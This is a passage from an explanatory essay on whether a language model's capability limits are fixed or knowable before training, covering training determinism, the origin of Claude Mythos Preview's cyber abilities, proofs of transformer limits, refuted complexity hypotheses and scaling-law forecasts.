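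People can sometimes forecast a result that the training setup doesn't fully determine. The chips used in training may add numbers in varying orders, and because they round as they go, two runs with the same setup can end with slightly different weights. A forecaster may still predict the average benchmark score well, much as an insurer predicts next year's claims without knowing who will make them.

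### The argument from design choices

The case for saying that developers settle a model's limits in advance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers choose the ingredients of training.
2. The ingredients fix the weights.
3. The weights fix how the model behaves.
4. So the developers' choices settle the model's limits before training begins.

The first premise is true, but developers choose most of the data in bulk, using filters and mixing ratios, and look only at samples. One person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 30,000 years to get through the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pre-training data. Developers also make some choices after training has begun, as the K2 Team did when it added a stage to stop its models from looping.

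The second premise is true with small corrections. Training is a long series of calculations, and even its "random" steps use numbers from a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Someone who keeps the data, the code, the seed and the order in which numbers are added the same will get the same weights again. Developers usually pick the seed arbitrarily, but changing it alone can change a model's scores.

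The third premise needs more care, because a model's behaviour also depends on how people use it. But the argument does show that if a model can write Python, something in its training caused that ability, and an exact repeat of the run would produce it again. New abilities therefore don't come from nowhere, though loose talk of emergence can make it sound as if they do.

Developers may not intend the limits that their choices give a model. The Olmo team, for example, chose the recipe that lowered its model's score on factual questions, but presumably nobody on the team wanted the drop. Developers may still be responsible for unintended effects they should have checked for, as other people are.

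The argument also doesn't show that anyone can know the limits beforehand. Imagine that a developer puts the complete recipe for training a model on a disc, with every token of data in order, all the code and the seed. The developer gives the disc to a mathematician who never makes mistakes and asks whether the finished model will score above 90% on a certain exam. The disc's contents determine the answer. But suppose the only way to find it is to carry out every step of the training and then give the model the exam. The mathematician could do this with pencil and paper, given an absurd amount of time, but she would have to train and test the model to learn the answer, so she would not know it in advance.

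A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The text completely determines the string, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find the string is to run the function.

The thought experiment proves that a limit can be fixed before training and still be unknowable until training is over. It doesn't prove that real models are like this, because it assumes there is no shortcut. Engineers have a shortcut for lifts, since calculating what the ropes can bear takes far less work than building the lift. Developers of language models also have some shortcuts, as they can prove a few limits and forecast some scores from small training runs. The argument from design choices doesn't show how much of the capability boundary these methods can reach, which has to be determined by mathematics and measurement.

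The mathematician would have trouble even after finishing the training. She would know the value of every weight, but as Trott points out, someone can know the values and the operations that use them without knowing which parts of the network produce which behaviour. She could try one input after another, but with K2-Horizon's vocabulary there are about 10^54 possible prompts of just ten tokens.

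### What the weights leave open

A model's weights fix the probability of each next token for a given input. Its capabilities also depend on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation, which people choose later, when they use the model. So even someone who could read the weights perfectly wouldn't find one capability boundary that holds for every use.

Developers now offer users some of this choice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it added an effort level between two existing ones to give users finer control over how much the model reasons about a hard problem before answering.

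Prompting a model to keep trying can also raise its score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports results from two versions of the ExploitBench hacking test. The model averaged 9.62 out of 16 when it worked without interruption until it stopped, and 10.14 when the test program prompted it to continue whenever it gave up early.

A model sometimes does better when it has fewer options. Anthropic gave several models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often after the testers removed the two most promising flaws. The testers guessed from a few transcripts that the model had recognised those two as good candidates, failed to exploit them, and neglected the rest.

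Tools can greatly extend what a model can do. In one task from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model had to rebuild a machine part as a 3D design from a drawing it had no way to view. It wrote a program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, then rebuilt the whole part, and did so repeatedly. A model with the same weights but no way to run code would presumably have failed.

A defender of the argument from design choices could reply that the weights fix a response to every possible input, including every possible result from a tool, so all of this was settled as well. That is correct about causes, but the model then has a different boundary for each combination of prompt, tools and token budget, and people choose the combination after training, sometimes with tools that didn't exist when training ended. They can't avoid this choice by defining the boundary as the best result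 over all possible prompts, because some of those prompts contain the answer, and a weak model could then "prove" a very hard theorem by copying it out.

### "Grown, not built"

CFG holds that advanced models are "grown, not built". In its view, even experts understand little of what goes on inside them, so researchers can find out what a model can do only by testing it or watching people use it. It compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. Developers release the model with some eggs still hidden, and users find them. For Trott, the "grown" metaphor is appealing because a gardener chooses the soil, the seeds and the amount of water but can't directly control how the plants grow.

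The early history of GPT-3 is consistent with this. When OpenAI first let selected people use the model in 2020, it wanted outside developers to help it explore what GPT-3 could do, according to *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Users soon posted demonstrations online. Digital Trends described one that wrote JavaScript to produce working web page layouts.

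Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI hadn't expected GPT-3 to speak Italian or write Python, and discovered during training that it could. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei thought a developer might have to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities, and worried that one could build a model "very good at like cyberattacks or something" without knowing it. Matuschak adds that people discovered the benefits of step-by-step prompting long after OpenAI developed GPT-3.

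These reports are good evidence that developers were surprised, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the abilities. GPT-3's training data came largely from the web, which contains plenty of Italian and code. Someone who had studied the data might well have guessed that the model would learn some of both, although it would have been much harder to guess how well.

Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains models, thinks people underestimate how far developers now choose what their models are good at. In his account, larger-scale pre-training brings broad but modest gains at great expense. When a model suddenly improves at one skill, he says, it is usually because the developer built data and training tasks for that skill and then applied RLVR. He believes that models have much unused capacity, and that a developer can quickly improve almost any skill whose results can be checked,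 given suitable tasks and enough worked examples for the model to start succeeding occasionally. His examples from the previous year are competition mathematics, competition programming and agentic software work. He writes that in his own work, small models have fairly easily reached levels that used to require models with more than a trillion weights.

Developers can also try to limit a particular ability. Anthropic said that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber skills than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from those efforts.

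Training tasks give developers more control than a gardener has but, as the K2 Team found with science, much less than an engineer has over a rated load. A plant breeder may be a better comparison. A breeder who wants a sweeter apple can select for sweetness and will probably get it, but has to taste the apple to know how sweet it is, and may find that it also bruises easily. If this comparison is right, Millidge can be right that developers intend many abilities, and CFG can also be right that they have to test the model to see the results.

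### The origin of Claude Mythos Preview's abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company didn't explicitly train the model for these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

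Their best-known figures come from the Firefox test. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," said Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing team, as quoted in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* In this case, Amodei's worry about an undetected ability to carry out cyberattacks didn't come true, because the company was looking for one.

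Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws in total, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. But Mythos Preview also did better outside Firefox. When Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

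If writing an exploit takes many steps, the success rates of the steps multiply, so general improvements could produce a jump as large as the one on Firefox. But practice on cyberattacks could also raise the success rate on each step.

Millidge suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and that most of the improvement came from that training. He argues that cyberattacks suit RLVR almost perfectly because there is an enormous amount of free software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the software for training coding agents, and it could have converted test environments from its safety evaluations. He calls all this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

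Those points show that Anthropic could easily have trained the model on cyberattacks, but not that it did. Millidge's better evidence is the pattern of the gains, which were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. Targeted training would produce that pattern, but general improvement might too, if cyber tasks have more steps than the others. Anthropic attributes the model's jump in overall ability to advances by its human researchers, but it has kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether those advances were related to security.

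Anthropic's statement is also less definite than it sounds. A company could truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained a model to write exploits even if the model's coding tasks included a few security exercises. Anthropic has said more clearly that it intentionally avoided training two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Both were given a standard version of the Firefox test, with five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. So were Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, for which Anthropic published results on the same software set-up as Opus 4.8.

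| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | What Anthropic says about the training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | Intentionally avoided cyber tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | Intentionally avoided cyber tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 177 | Not explicitly trained to have these abilities |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | No statement in the introduction to the cyber results |

Opus 5 produced six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of the training of both. Opus 5 also completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. These results make Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview much more believable, because they suggest that general training can produce much of this skill at cyber tasks.

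Opus 5 may have had indirect help, however. Its knowledge runs to May 2026. By then, Firefox's developers had fixed the flaws and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so its training data could have included discussions of either. Some of the data came from other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If Mythos Preview was one of them, Opus 5 could have learned from its output. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed.

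On another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in almost the same share of programs (79.4% and 80.0%), but Opus 5 turned flaws into complete exploits on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. One would expect this sort of gap if the Mythos models had practised writing exploits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that the lack of cyber training played a part but suspects that size matters too, since a bigger model may gain most on the most complex tasks. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't separate the two explanations, because the models may differ in both training and size.

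The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to check which tasks Anthropic used in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. If none of them rewarded cyberattacks, Millidge's hypothesis is wrong. If some did, saved copies of the model from different points in training could help show how much those tasks contributed. Anthropic's account would gain support if the model could already write exploits after general coding practice, and Millidge's would if that ability rose sharply once the security tasks began. Testers would have to give the early copies many attempts and good prompts, because RLVR can make an existing ability look new.

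A cleaner experiment would train a second model of the same size with the same recipe but without any security tasks. That would separate the effect of size from the effect of practice, but it would probably cost too much to do just to settle this question.

Millidge also predicts that developers using RLVR on existing open models will reach similar levels of cyberattack skill, probably within a year of Mythos Preview's announcement. If they do so with much smaller models, that would show that targeted training is enough to produce the skill, though not that Anthropic used it. If they make a serious attempt and fall well short, that would count against his view that the main obstacle is building the training tasks, not the size of the model.

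## Limits that can be proved before training

A theorem can apply to a model before it is trained, because it can cover every possible setting of the weights. A simple example is that a 100-token answer can't list 200 names. To prove less obvious limits, researchers specify a design, including the number of layers and the precision of its arithmetic, and show that no choice of weights would let a network of that design do a certain task. More training data can't remove such a limit, because training only chooses among those weights.

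Proofs of this kind are hard to find. The best-known open problem in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One such problem is finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Lance Fortnow, who studies the limits of computation, points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving the answer is no would require showing, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails to find such groups quickly. He sees no good way to do it. Researchers have proved more about the limits of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, because it is much more restricted.

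### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each position in the text with earlier positions and gives it a weighted average of their numbers. A small network then processes each position separately. One trip through all the layers, called a pass, produces one new token. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of work per pass whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

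William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem. In outline, the proof has four steps:

1. A threshold gate takes in any number of yes-or-no signals and outputs yes if enough of them are yes. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of levels stays fixed as the input gets longer, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.
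2. Such circuits can add up a long list of numbers, multiply, divide and compare, all in a fixed number of levels, provided that each number has few digits.
3. Attention and the small networks consist of these operations, so a fixed number of levels can do the work of one layer.
4. The whole model needs that number of levels times its number of layers, and neither figure depends on the length of the input.

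A transformer can therefore solve only TC0 problems in a single pass, whatever its weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps support this conclusion. TC0 still includes substantial problems, such as sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers.

A model can get past this limit by writing out its work. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, so a model that writes 500 tokens before its answer makes 500 passes, and each can build on the ones before. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps. The first three rows below give its results for an input of *n* tokens, and the other two come from the overview.

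| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most slightly more: problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once |
| Some power of *n* | Solve any problem in P, the class of problems with reasonably fast methods |
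| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can do |

To prove the last result, researchers treat the written tokens as a record of a simulated computer's memory. In each pass, attention finds the computer's current state and the value last stored in the memory cell being read. The model then writes down the effect of the next instruction.

### A chain of swaps

Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E. Someone swaps the balls in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 5. Which ball is now in position 2? A model that can write steps records the row after each swap:

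BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ACBED, ACEBD, ADEBC

The answer is D. The model can easily write each row in one pass because it needs only the previous row and the next swap. A chain of *n* swaps takes *n* rows.

A model that must answer at once has to combine the swaps inside its layers. It could merge them in pairs, so that six swaps become three rearrangements, then two, then one. Merging *n* swaps this way takes about log₂ *n* rounds, which is 10 for 1,024 swaps and about 20 for a million. Any given model has a fixed number of layers, so the method fails once the chain is long enough to need more rounds than those layers can carry out.

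Complexity theorists have proved that if TC0 circuits, which have a fixed number of levels, could follow every chain of swaps on five objects by any method, TC0 would equal NC1, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. With only four objects, a TC0 circuit can follow any chain of swaps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same problem to show that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer without written steps can't take two separate chains of linked points and always find the end of the chain that contains a given point.

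The limit on swaps is much weaker in practice, because the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit while the model stays the same size. A prompt that fits in K2-Horizon's 512,000-token window contains fewer than 2¹⁹ swaps, so 19 rounds of merging would be enough to follow them. If each round takes one or two layers, a 40-layer model could in principle follow any chain that fits in its window. A model that can run code can avoid the limit altogether by writing a short program to do the swaps.

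### Looking up one fact to find another

A related limit concerns composing functions, which means feeding the result of one look-up into another. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of 10,000 people, then the birthplace of each, and ends with the question "Where was Ana's mother born?" A transformer with only one layer has to gather information from the list of birthplaces before it has identified Ana's mother, so that information would have to include everyone's birthplace.

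A layer runs attention in several parallel units called heads. With 64 heads, each collecting 128 numbers of 16 bits, the final position receives about 131,000 bits. A list of 10,000 people, each with one of 10,000 possible birthplaces, contains 10,000 × log₂ 10,000, or about 133,000 bits. The final position can't receive all of that information, so the model must get some lists wrong, whatever its weights. This argument doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis.

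A second layer solves the problem, because the first can find the mother and the second can look up her birthplace. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the limit to any fixed number of layers. For each number of layers, there is some longer series of look-ups that the model can't complete unless it gets wider as the lists grow. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes their results as the first unconditional bounds for multi-layer transformers of the type used in chatbots.

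These are worst-case results about arbitrary lists in the prompt, so a model may still answer most such questions correctly. It may also have memorised the combined fact in training if the people are famous. If it can write down the mother's name first, it can split the hard question into two easy ones.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

A proof that some weights would solve a problem doesn't show that training will find them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) distinguishes expressivity, meaning what a design can represent, from capacity, meaning what actual models of finite size achieve. It places practical transformers "far inside" the boundary set by expressivity.

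Multiplication belongs to TC0, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out a transformer multiplying long numbers in one pass. Language models were still bad at it for years, and some of their errors came from the way tokens split up digits. Stronger assumptions can produce a limit. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) derives bounds on written steps for models that attend to selected positions instead of averaging over all of them. The paper cautions that these bounds "do not quantify the reasoning requirements of deployed systems".

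In theory, a transformer can follow a chain of any length by writing out its steps. But a model that tracks each swap correctly 99.9% of the time will get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The model scored 20.6% when trained to write out its working and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. This result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has shown that these problems lie outside TC0. The step-by-step method may simply have been easier to learn.

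Some researchers have proved results about training itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which training leads to reasoning that works on longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows that outcome-based reinforcement learning does so only with the right data. These proofs usually cover small models and artificial tasks, so they are still far from predicting what a commercial model will learn.

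### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a much more general limit on learning in 1996. Averaged over all possible patterns, no learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner sees the correct yes-or-no answers to six of eight questions and has to predict the other two. Those two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely, any method, however sophisticated, gets one of the two right on average, the same as flipping a coin. This holds for any number of questions.

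The "no-free-lunch" theorem assumes that every pattern is equally likely, and most possible patterns are noise. The real world is far more regular. For example, someone who has read a thousand documents about apples can predict a good deal of the next one. So people are wrong when they take the theorem to show that a general-purpose AI is impossible.

Without that assumption, we can conclude only that a learner has to favour some patterns over others and will do badly where the patterns it favours don't hold. This is also true of people, and it doesn't show which tasks a particular language model will fail.

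### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can determine the abilities of every software system from its code and data, such as a model's weights.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. To see why, take any program P and write a new one that first runs P, ignores the result, and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly exactly when P finishes running. A checker that worked for every program could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The same argument works for every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

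Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that people can mostly learn about neural networks, like arbitrary programs, only from their inputs and outputs. The comparison is an analogy, because Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a fixed context window and a cap on answer length. Such a model has a finite number of possible prompts and always finishes, so a tester could in principle try them all, though in practice there are far too many.

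The theorem does apply to agents that can run any program with unlimited time and memory. Even then, it rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer about every agent. A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" is possible, and so is a proof about one particular agent. Fortnow's post also gives an example of programs succeeding in practice despite a worst-case result. They now solve or approximate many real instances of problems with no known fast general method, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

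### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

The limit on following swaps depends on the unproved hypothesis that TC0 and NC1 differ. Some limits on the speed of attention depended on a different hypothesis, which turned out to be false.

Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta et al. (2026) proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, any method that gives the same results needs close to *n*² time for *n* tokens, even when the lists of numbers being compared are quite short.

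Trying every combination of true and false to see whether one satisfies a logical formula with *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was the conjecture that no method could do substantially better on all formulas as their clauses got longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps for any fixed clause length. That exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false too.

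Gupta and colleagues' bound has therefore lost its stated support, but it could still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. SETH also implied the narrower Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. This concerns a problem in which a computer receives two lists of *n* strings of zeros and ones and looks for a string from each list such that the two have no 1 in the same place. The hypothesis holds that no method is much faster than trying all *n*² pairs. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, assume this hypothesis instead of SETH in stating the *n*² bound for attention.

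Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is still open. The new algorithms for logical formulas aren't known to help with it. Chukhin also proved a version of the hypothesis unconditionally, but only for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of levels. The bound on attention still stands, but with less support, because the implication from SETH was one of the main reasons to believe the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis.

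| Limit | Hypothesis it needs | Status of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One pass solves only TC0 problems | None | – |
| One pass can't follow every chain of swaps | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open |
| A fixed number of layers limits chains of look-ups | None | – |
| No free lunch; Rice's theorem | None | – |
| Attention needs nearly *n*² time (Gupta et al.) | SETH | False |
| Attention needs nearly *n*² time (Huang and Chen) | Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis | Open |

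The bounds on attention limit speed, so they affect how long a model takes to process long prompts more than what it can do with them. Faster methods also exist for special cases. Huang and Chen's method takes time roughly proportional to *n* when each list has two or three numbers. With 128 numbers per list, a common size in real models, their formula gives about *n*^1.97, which is barely faster than the standard *n*^2.

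It is unclear how far the remaining hypotheses can be trusted. About two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing several such hypotheses, and he published the notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One hypothesis concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Gasarch thought it takes *n*² time mainly because many people had tried and failed to do better, though he granted that this wasn't mathematical evidence. In October, an AI-discovered method described in Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) reduced the time to *n*^1.9992.

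On a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the work before counting overheads, so a false hypothesis can still be a good guide to practice. The case for TC0 ≠ NC1 also depends largely on failed attempts, so October's results are a reason to be somewhat less sure of it. Theorists are already looking for replacements for the disproved hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that a 1990 hypothesis about logical formulas remains plausible.

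AI systems may settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. In November 2026 they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof doesn't supply a technique for separating ordinary classes of problems.

### Predictions without proofs

Experts have also predicted limits on AI without proving them. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained anything so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. By spring 2023 OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. Nearly all of their pre-training data dated from before the interview, so they probably hadn't learned the answer from it. LeCun's mistake seems to have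 been his premise about text, which contains a lot of indirect evidence about how objects move.

Fortnow was more cautious. He wrote, also in 2022, that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that AI was "a long way" from taking one of his papers, filling in the details of the informal proofs and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he did not imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. But he had suggested combining machine learning with symbolic mathematical tools, and AI developers now routinely use such software to check their systems' proofs.

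*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. OpenAI's system later proved that five are not enough either. It found an entirely different approach, rather than searching for a bigger network as Gasarch initially assumed.

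None of these successes contradicts a theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their result for a particular kind of machine under stated conditions, and a later model that follows a long chain of swaps by writing out steps or running code does not meet those conditions. LeCun's prediction covered every future model trained on text, but it depended on a guess about what text contains.

In a new prediction in the 3 December 2026 Computational Complexity post on P versus NP, Fortnow said he doesn't expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", partly because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm. A reader objected that someone a few centuries ago could have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to pack spheres, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture. The TC0 theorem supports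 the reader's point, since it also rules out infinitely many sets of weights.

Fortnow's better reason is that nobody has a promising approach. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had similar doubts about proving that the time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices must grow substantially faster than *n*². Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected this proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI's system had proved the result the day before, with an exponent of exactly 9/4.

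## How well abilities can be forecast before training

Experts have a poor record of predicting what AI will never do, but developers make a narrower kind of forecast that has been more accurate. Before paying for a large training run, developers train a series of small models with the same recipe, measure how the results change with size, and extrapolate to the large model.

### Scaling laws for loss

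A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss, or its score on a test, to the compute, data or number of weights used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form for loss:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and L∞ is a floor that more compute can't lower, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. Developers find L∞, A and α by fitting the curve to their small runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap above the floor by the same fraction, so plotting the gap against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

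Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, reach losses of 3.700, 3.289 and 2.962. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.411 and the second by 0.327, which is 79.6% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 79.6% as much as the one before, a run with a million units will end at a loss of about 2.20, and the loss will stay above about 1.69 however much compute is used.

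Small errors in the losses of the smaller runs become larger errors in the forecast. Changing only the random seed moved the loss by about 0.008 in the 300-million-weight models described earlier. If the middle loss had been higher by that amount, at 3.297 instead of 3.289, the same method would forecast a loss of 2.10 for the large run and a floor of 1.31. Developers can reduce this error by fitting many runs, but they can't remove it.

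*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the method popular by showing that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. Van Duijn and colleagues give the paper's exponents as about 0.076 for the number of weights and 0.095 for data, in formulas with no lower limit on the loss. By those figures, doubling the weights lowers the loss by about 5% if data isn't the bottleneck. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

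The same paper advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, they would use about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 other researchers found that weights and data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little data. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method that mainly affect small models.

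Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws' predictions on a model of 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as how fast the weights change. No law was visible when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but one appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. They also repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs. The resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it and levelled off at very different values.

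No theorem guarantees that a scaling law will hold beyond the largest training run so far, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a "local empirical model". A developer who forecasts how a larger model will perform has to extrapolate from tests of smaller ones.

### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code excluded from the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and the final loss closely matched it.

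OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. This time it extrapolated from small models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured each problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and found that the average of −log(pass rate) across problems fell roughly as a power of compute.

If a small model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its success rate is minus infinity, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method worked on problems that small models already solved sometimes, but it gave no forecast for the hardest problems, where an ability might have appeared for the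 first time.

In another test, called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have wrongly predicted a poor result. OpenAI gave the task as an example when it wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

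OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders can't check how much skill the successful forecasts took. The forecasts are still an achievement, because OpenAI recorded the HumanEval predictions before training finished, and few developers have publicly done the same since.

### Why low loss doesn't settle performance on a task

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any one skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of one in a hundred to getting nearly all of them right, the loss on them falls from 4.6 to about 0.1. The average loss falls by only 0.000045, far less than it varies between two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

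Another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), is that they depend on the probability a model puts on the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives the same two options 0.35 and 0.40, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too.

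Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer trained on the same data. On several easy benchmarks, models with equal loss had similar scores regardless of version. Earlier work they cite found the same when model size and training settings changed. A developer can therefore judge which of two designs is better by comparing their losses, even without knowing which abilities a given loss will bring.

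Forecasting abilities from loss stops working when the training data change. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels could reach the same loss on a third kind of text yet be good at quite different things. Developers often change their data, so this exception covers many cases.

### The dispute over emergence

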